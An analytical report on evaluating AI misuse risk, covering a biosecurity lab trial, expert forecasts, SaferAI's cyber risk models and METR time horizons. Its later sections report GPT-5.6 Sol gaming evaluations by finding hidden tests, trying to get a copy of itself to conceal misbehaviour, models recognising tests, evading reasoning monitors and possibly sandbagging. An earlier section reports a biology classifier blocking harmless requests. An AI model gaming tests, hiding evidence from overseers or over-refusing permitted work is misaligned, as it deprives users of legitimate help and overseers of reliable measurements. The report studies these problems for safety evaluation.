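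The trial does not support the stronger reading of the benchmark scores, that a model which beats virologists on an exam can replace their help. If it could, far more than 5 per cent of the novices should have finished. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why they didn't. First, experts write the exam questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Second, some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less, and 40 per cent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image.

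Defenders of benchmarks can fairly argue that a test may help identify models that pose little risk even if it is poor at identifying dangerous ones. A model that can't answer the questions, even after a serious effort to bring out its abilities, is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Benchmarks are also faster than laboratory trials. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, six months after its last session, and by then developers had released newer models. No one appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. A company that waited for such evidence before each release would release very little, but if it released first, it would learn the result too late.

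The validity objection applies even more strongly to training compute, which is the same whether or not a model learned any virology. Still, the trial is a good reason to use exam scores only as a screen and to stop describing them as measures of what a novice could do.

### Experts tie their estimates to a test

If test scores don't translate directly into risk, researchers can ask experts to estimate the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, collected estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if language models gained certain abilities.

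The median specialist put the baseline risk of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent under several hypothetical AI abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If each such epidemic killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would rise from 300 deaths a year to 1,500. That increase would justify considerable inconvenience, provided the specialists are right about what a test score implies.

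The trial partly tested this kind of judgement. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the trial's main result. The table shows the median predictions and the rates Hong and colleagues had planned for.

| Prediction | Internet only | With language models |
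|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Hong and colleagues, when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. They seem to have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner. Every group wrongly expected the models to raise the success rate, and the full panel expected them to more than double it.

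After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This change is small for such a surprising result, but it is defensible because the outbreaks in question included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices, and because the trial's uncertainty was large.

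Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to suppose that a repeat with newer models found that 25 per cent of participants succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. Given that fivefold gain in the laboratory, the panel's median risk estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7 per cent. The specialists in the earlier study had multiplied their estimate by five for hypothetical abilities that included a score on a written test. The panels and questions differed, and the second panel had just seen a trial fail to find an effect, but it is still odd for an exam result to move estimates more than successful laboratory work would. The 1.5 per cent figure looks more like a measure of the specialists' alarm in 2025 than a reliable conversion from score to risk.

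The second panel did not expect the gap to close quickly. Its median forecast was that 7 per cent of novices with language models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030.

### The 2026 ratings and the cost of caution

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

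Claims about the lower threshold have become stronger since 2025. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 abilities. Sixteen months earlier, the company had said only that it couldn't rule out something similar. The new judgment may well be correct, since the newer models are much stronger than those in the trial, but no published laboratory trial of these newer models supports it.

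Anthropic's doubt is now about the higher threshold, CB-2. In June it called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In May 2025 uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to apply the next level of safeguards. It apparently no longer is for CB-2, although Anthropic kept the expanded biological safeguards it already applied to its strongest public models.

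ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company documents, records that the threshold in Anthropic's policy used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but under the older wording it would be harder to argue that a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers had not crossed the threshold.

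A trial with novices can't resolve this, because CB-2 is about what a model adds to people who are already skilled. Showing that a model can replace a leading specialist would require a trial with specialists, who are few and expensive, and the researchers couldn't reasonably ask them to develop a new weapon. The danger from skilled users isn't purely hypothetical. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways it said could support weapons development.

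When safeguards are too cautious, much of the harm falls on biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that when Anthropic launched the model in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Users complained that harmless requests triggered the block and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules, which cut the number of diverted requests by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now get through far more often, but the safeguards still cover work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

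False positives do the most harm in those fields. Developing a live vaccine can mean growing the pathogen it protects against, so the request looks much the same whoever makes it. With Opus 5.5, organisations whose research suffers can apply to a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Access then depends on who is asking rather than on the question, which will probably help established laboratories more than students or researchers without an institution.

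## A cyberattack scenario turned into a risk estimate

A laboratory trial or a hacking test covers only part of an attack. To estimate the total harm, analysts also need to know how many people will attempt the attack, how often they will succeed and how much damage each success will do. Cybercrime suits such estimates because attacks are frequent and their costs appear in surveys and payment records. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published risk models for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. It advises against using the exact figures for decisions, but the models show which assumptions matter and how much changing one of them alters the estimate.

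### The Code of Practice's scenario duties

The European Union already asks for this kind of analysis from developers whose models pose systemic risk, in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts led the drafting of the chapter. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

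A developer that signs the code first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose and writes scenarios for each. It then collects information that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of cyberattacks in a normal year. It tests the model, builds a risk model and estimates the size of the risk. Finally, it compares the estimate with the criteria for accepting the risk. The law firm BCLP says the developer must report this work to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market, and repeat the assessment at least every 12 months.

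Because the scenarios come first, a developer should be able to explain why it ran each test. Company safety policies often work the other way round, with a high test score triggering safeguards. In SaferAI's account of its method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that such policies limit a model's capabilities without measuring the risk. A company may then add a safeguard without knowing how much harm it prevents. The code's procedure could provide the missing risk measurement, but a developer that writes its own scenarios and criteria can also choose ones its model will pass.

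### Splitting an attack into numbers

Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They intend the method for all four risks that the code treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over an AI system. So far they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

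Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe the nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept the combinations that were realistic, historically common and likely to become more harmful with AI. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to the most capable state agencies. The scenarios include one of invoice fraud by email, two of sabotage against electricity suppliers and one of espionage.

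The probability of success takes the most work. The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types, and included a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. The overall probability is then:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Experts have to estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the one before, because multiplying average success rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose that half of all networks are weak, so each of two steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and half are strong, so each succeeds 10 per cent of the time. On average each step succeeds half the time, and multiplying the averages gives a 25 per cent chance of completing both. The true chance is 41 per cent, because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably in a weak network,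 where the second step is also likely to succeed.

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline, the expected loss when attackers get no useful help from AI. Their example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, aimed at small and medium-sized companies:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That is 128 successful attacks a year. The first two inputs are fairly rough. To get 10 groups, the team started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and made assumptions about how many were large enough, chose such targets and used this method. They considered anything from 1 to 40 groups plausible. Three ways of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the team settled on 200 because they gave most weight to the first, which is based on staff time. The damage figure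 has better evidence, mainly from surveys of companies, although average ransom payments vary a lot from year to year.

The team could check the result against recorded ransom payments. If other ransomware criminals earned about as much per person, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, recorded $813 million in 2024. This makes a hundredfold error unlikely, but it doesn't confirm each input, because an estimate with too many groups and too few attempts could give the same total.

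### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Fifty criminal groups each attempt the same four-step attack four times a year. Each successful attack costs the victim $20 million. An AI system then helps the groups make more attempts and succeed more often at the two middle steps.

| Input or result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
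| Probability of step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of step 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of step 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Probability of step 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 31.5 |
| Expected loss per year | $200 million | $630 million |

The expected loss rises 3.15-fold (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.4) because the three increases multiply, although no single input rises by more than half. A safety policy that set a threshold for each ability separately, and was triggered only if one of them doubled, would miss this increase.

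Suppose the experts agree on everything except the probability of success at the second step, for which their estimates range from 0.2 to 0.8. The expected loss is $1,050 million times that probability, so it ranges from $210 million to $840 million. At the low end, the AI system makes the groups worse at the second step, perhaps by misleading them, and the extra attempts and the improvement at the third step are both needed to offset this. At the high end, the expected loss is more than four times the baseline.

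This is a wide range, but a developer may not need to narrow it much. Suppose its acceptance criterion allows the model to add at most $150 million a year to expected losses, and its safeguards keep the model away from three-quarters of the groups. If the second step has a probability of 0.6, the best estimate, the model adds a quarter of $430 million, or $107.5 million, and passes. At 0.8 it adds $160 million and fails. The model stops passing at about 0.76, so the experts only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below that figure, and the developer knows to test the second step next.

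The calculation also estimates how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Without them, the model would fail at the best estimate. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their published models and assumed that attackers have full access to the AI system, because determined users can still get around the restrictions on leading models. They say a factor for access could be added. No step in the calculation uses training compute.

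### Asking experts what a test score means

Filling in the right-hand column for a real AI system requires deciding how a test score changes each input. Murray and colleagues used two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 competition-style hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimated each input, assuming that attackers had an AI system able to solve every task up to a given difficulty.

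The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study of the ransomware scenario. For each input and level of difficulty, each specialist gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Each person provided about 50 sets of these figures. The specialists then discussed their reasoning at an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates on their own.

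The process takes weeks or months for a single scenario. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to play five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for each input from that expert's range, and multiplied the values to get a total loss. The totals from many thousands of runs show how likely each level of loss is, if the experts are right. Using one expert per run matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. If each run mixed experts, high and low guesses would tend to cancel out and the range of losses would look too narrow.

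The simulation also shows why a best guess can differ from an average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a distribution whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

In the invented example, suppose the best guess is 50 groups but anything from 10 to 200 is possible. The mean is (10 + 4 × 50 + 200) / 6, or about 68. The expected loss with AI would then be $861 million instead of $630 million, even though the best guess is still 50.

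### What the nine models found

With the AI systems available in late 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They were higher still when an AI system was assumed to solve every benchmark task. More capable attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. Depending on the scenario, most of the increase came from more attackers, a better chance of success or more damage per attack, but never mainly from more attempts per attacker. If that is right, no single safeguard would prevent most of the added harm in every scenario.

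The largest relative increase was for the amateur who commits invoice fraud by email. The simulated experts pointed out that AI can write personalised messages and collect information about victims. That is plausible, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The result therefore depends much more on Claude's predictions about fraud than on any measured ability to commit it.

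Expected losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI tools of the time may have hindered skilled attackers, but the team found that part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the invented example, the baseline range of 10 to 200 groups, with a best guess of 50, has a mean of 68. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the number to 55, with a range of 45 to 65, the mean drops to 55. The calculated risk then falls by about a fifth, even though the best guess has risen by a tenth.

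Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The risk estimates for scenarios without a human panel may therefore be too low. The humans may also have been too pessimistic, as biosecurity forecasters were when they predicted that AI would more than double novices' success in the laboratory.

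### From a network range to a probability

When a benchmark consists of separate tasks, experts have to guess whether an AI system could complete a whole attack. A cyber range tests this more directly. It is a practice network on which a person or an AI system tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023, uses a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

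In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on such simulations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete the attack, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises.

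Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were below 7 per cent, three or more successes would be very unlikely, and if it were above 65 per cent, three or fewer would be very unlikely. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side of 30 per cent would take about 80 attempts.

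This uncertainty greatly affects a risk estimate. If the range result replaced the two middle steps of the invented example, the expected loss would be $1,500 million times the success rate, or $450 million at 30 per cent. Across the confidence interval, it would run from about $100 million to $980 million. The lower figure is below the $200 million baseline, which makes little sense, because groups could stop using an AI system that made them less effective.

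More attempts would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't make the range more like a real network. According to The Decoder, the range had no active defenders and no security monitoring. Even modest defences could greatly reduce the success rate over 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each step, the attacker would get past them all only 19 per cent of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19), and the overall success rate would fall from 30 to about 6 per cent. In practice an AI system can retry some steps, and defenders don't watch every step equally closely, so this calculation only illustrates how sensitive the success rate is to defences.

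Other differences could make the range underestimate the danger. Criminals can step in when the AI system gets stuck, and they can try many companies and pursue only the attacks that go well. Some real networks also have hardly any monitoring. The range may be a reasonable guide to attacks on companies with such networks but a poor guide to attacks on a bank.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI found the model can't reliably attack hardened networks by itself. A test range without defenders is weak evidence either way. Using the result in a risk model reduces the guesswork, but an analyst still has to ask experts how much to adjust it.

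In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it in 3 of 10. The increase between the Mythos versions is weak evidence of progress, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time by chance. The second range is better evidence, since no model had finished it before and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that its estimates can change significantly between versions of the same model, so a risk estimate made for the first version may already be out of date when the next one arrives.

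The Decoder also reports that the newest models do too well in AISI's test environment for it to measure further progress. SaferAI chose its benchmarks partly because AI systems were still far from perfect scores on them. Once an AI system reaches the maximum score, the risk model produces the same estimate for it and any stronger successor.

### Attacks missing from the list

An estimate covers only the scenarios the analysts thought of. The nine cyber scenarios lean towards familiar crimes because historical frequency was one of the selection criteria. That makes the baselines more reliable, but an AI catastrophe may well take an unfamiliar form. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The analysts would have to estimate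 the number of new attackers without a baseline to multiply. For attacks nobody has imagined, they say a different approach is needed.

Risk analysts in other industries look for missing scenarios by comparing two kinds of analysis. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through its possible causes. An event tree starts with a single failure and follows its possible consequences. An AI developer could do the same by working back from a regional power cut and forward from a model's ability to find software flaws.

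The methods are less complete for AI than for a reactor. Engineers have the reactor's drawings, and its valves fail by accident, whereas attackers look for weaknesses that the analysts missed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another SaferAI paper, warns that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models based on past data obsolete.

The nine models leave out how defenders adapt, partly because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster. This omission could make the estimates too high. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders have already repaired, so the same AI system can raise or lower the probability of a step.

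If the estimates for the listed scenarios are sound, their total is a lower limit on the risk. A developer whose total exceeds its acceptance criterion therefore has good reason to hold the model back. A total below the criterion is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the missing scenarios could raise the actual risk above it.

### Expert disagreement and false precision

Murray and colleagues cite a precedent from the nuclear industry, which has long used structured panels of experts to estimate probabilities for which there is little data. This precedent shows that regulators can work with expert judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgements about AI are accurate. Nuclear experts can often compare their estimates with the failure records of pumps and valves, but there is no comparable record of how the number of ransomware groups changes as AI models score higher on Cybench.

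Some of the human panel's answers were odd. One specialist, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, estimated that AI would reduce an input to a third of its baseline value. Another gave the same estimate for easy and hard benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues also checked whether specialists who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as people might if they knew their colleagues disagreed with them. The correlation between disagreement and range width averaged only 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one person, so some of the ranges are probably too narrow.

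This supports the charge of false precision. Repeating the simulation 100,000 times accurately calculates what the experts' guesses imply, but adds no information about attackers. The repetition still makes the estimate look thorough, and the $630 million figure looks like a measurement.

SaferAI replies that vague language hides the same uncertainty. If one expert says that AI "significantly" helps criminals and another disagrees, they may not know whether they differ about the number of attacks or their success rate. With numbers, they can find the input they disagree about, which was the second step in the invented example. It is also easier to disprove a prediction that losses will rise tenfold than one that they will rise "significantly". These are good reasons to publish the estimates and argue about them, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate enough to use in deciding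 whether a company may release a model.

American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours means one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, which is too long for any manufacturer to observe. Engineers can instead combine failure rates they can measure. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a shared fault disables all three once in a million hours, the true rate is about 1,000 times the limit. The assumption of independence is the weak point of this method even for aircraft, and an intelligent attacker will look for shared faults.

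Nuclear regulation is a more useful model because it can work with rough estimates. Britain sets an upper and a lower limit, a factor of 100 apart, for the risk of a death among the public. Koessler and colleagues explain that a company whose risk falls between the limits must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Estimates that differ by a factor of four, as in the invented example, would usually both fall between the limits and lead to the same duty. A tenfold disagreement, like the one between SaferAI's human and simulated experts, would more often put the estimates on opposite sides of a limit.

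Murray and colleagues mention a related proposal to report AI risks in bands instead of precise figures. Each band would cover a range of probabilities or levels of harm, which could span an order of magnitude or more. Bands would suit the quality of the evidence better and give a developer less reason to adjust an input slightly to get under a limit, except when the estimate is near the edge of a band.

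### Checking an estimate against events

Analysts can check the baseline estimate for ordinary ransomware against payment records, and if AI makes attacks much more common, later records should show it. Estimates of catastrophic risk are much harder to check. Even when the yearly total in the invented example reaches $840 million, no single attack comes close to the $1 billion in damage at which California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic. A model that estimates expected annual loss well may be of little use for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

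Suppose, to extend the example, that one successful attack in 1,000 spreads to other companies and costs $20 billion instead of $20 million. With AI, there are 31.5 successful attacks a year, so such a disaster happens about once every 32 years. Its contribution to the expected loss is:

31.5 × 0.001 × $20 billion = $630 million a year

This doubles the previous total. Without AI, the same disaster would happen about once a century. The chance of a decade with no such disaster would be 90 per cent without AI and 73 per cent with it. Analysts could therefore learn very little from a quiet decade about whether AI had tripled the risk.

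Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extreme events poorly. They asked experts for an average with a range around it, and people find it hard to include rare disasters in an average. They suggest modelling these events separately and note that a decision-maker may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a given amount.

If a certain kind of catastrophe hasn't happened in 30 years, its rate over that period was probably below one a decade, but the record can't distinguish a rate of one in 50 years from one in 1,000. It also covers a period when attackers had much weaker AI systems, or none.

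Nuclear and aviation analysts have the same problem with the rarest accidents. They partly address it by learning from smaller, more common failures, which has improved their methods over decades. AI companies could likewise study attempted misuse that their safeguards stopped, attacks that failed halfway and incidents that caused limited damage. This evidence would help check individual steps, such as how often AI-assisted attackers get past a company's monitoring. Much of it is private, because victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations and criminals rarely publish their failures. A regulator that wants better risk estimates may therefore first have to require companies to report more incidents.

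## GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores and the gaming of tests

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published three estimates of the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Counting the runs in which the model cheated as failures gave 11.3 hours, discarding them gave about 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities.

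GPT-5.6 Sol's highest score is about 24 times its lowest. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a 24-fold gain takes about 18 months. Anyone who uses such a score in a risk estimate needs to know how the testers treated cheating.

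### How METR measures a time horizon

The hours describe how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To find those times, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model then makes six attempts at each of more than 100 tasks, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to them:

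P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. With a horizon of four hours and β equal to 1, the model would complete a one-hour task 80 per cent of the time and a 16-hour task 20 per cent of the time.

Real results are less smooth. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

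To estimate the horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and harder ones it usually fails. METR has few very long tasks, so since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Two of Sol's three figures are far above that limit.

### Three ways to count a cheat

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

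| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None published |

An invented example shows how one set of runs can produce such different figures. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly 30 times, fails honestly 30 times and cheats 40 times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers discard those runs and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. With β equal to 1, the horizon is t × P / (1 − P):

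Failure: 16 × 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 7 hours

Discarded: 16 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 16 hours

Success: 16 × 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 37 hours

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding those runs removes failures from the score if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. It also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

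Each interval also leaves out the possibility that its way of counting is wrong, so the overall uncertainty is wider than the standard estimate's 5 to 40 hours. Estimates for the best models were already imprecise before Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that it has few very long tasks and must guess how long people would need for them more often than for shorter ones. Her colleague David Rein, quoted by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

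METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The standard estimate is at least consistent with this conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the estimate puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR's conclusion seems reasonable, but some of the evidence came from the company being evaluated, and the long-term trend would be a poor guide if Sol had departed from it.

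The cheating is evidence about capability. A model that finds hidden source code has shown some skill at exploiting computer systems. That skill matters for a cyberattack, even if it doesn't show much about whether the model could complete the software project METR set. An evaluator who records only a failure loses that information.

Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item, reports that GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours when exploits counted as successes. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's score by a factor of 2.3 and Sol's by a factor of about 24.

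### Measurements since June

METR publishes a horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it is confident in. At the start of September 2026, its public list had no entry for Sol, and the most recent addition was from May.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Some of the new tasks are much longer, and some call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The models did worse where no program could check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

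Longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but it still has to decide how to count attempts in which a model cheats. Adding them also makes new figures harder to compare with old ones. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

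### When a model recognises the test

A model can also produce a misleading result by behaving differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run.

How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model would break a certain rule in 10 per cent of ordinary uses but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, evaluators will see it break the rule in 7.9 per cent of runs, which is low but still a clear warning. If it recognises 95 per cent, they will see this in only 0.5 per cent of runs and could easily miss it. Evaluators could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but they can count only the cases that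 leave a sign, usually in the model's written reasoning.

The problem appears to be growing. According to the OpenAI report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects later models to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess, but evaluators can't safely assume he is wrong. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also sandbag. Mowshowitz raises this possibility because GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on some biology tests, but he offers no evidence that it sandbagged.

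Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model appeared to cheat and conceal far less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. There is some basis for this worry, as OpenAI's own incidents included Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

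### What the developer can influence

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, suggests that a company's METR score depends partly on the topics it trains on, and that Anthropic's models may have done poorly on some two-to-four-hour tasks because the company avoided training on cybersecurity. The claim about Anthropic is speculation, but the general point is sound. If a few tasks on one topic account for much of the weight at a given task length, training on that topic can raise the whole estimate. The model does get better at those tasks, but the score then overstates its ability at everything else.

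The company can also choose which results to publish and how to compare them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its new model 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. OpenAI's model was scored on all 122 tasks, but Fable was scored on only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings.

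If Fable scored 50 per cent on its 113 tasks, for example, full marks on the other nine would raise its overall score to 53.7 per cent, and no marks would lower it to 46.3 per cent. OpenAI's lead could then be anything from 1.8 to 9.2 points. The leaderboard excluded the nine tasks, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI manipulated the result, but a reader who saw only the 5.5-point lead would not know how uncertain it was.

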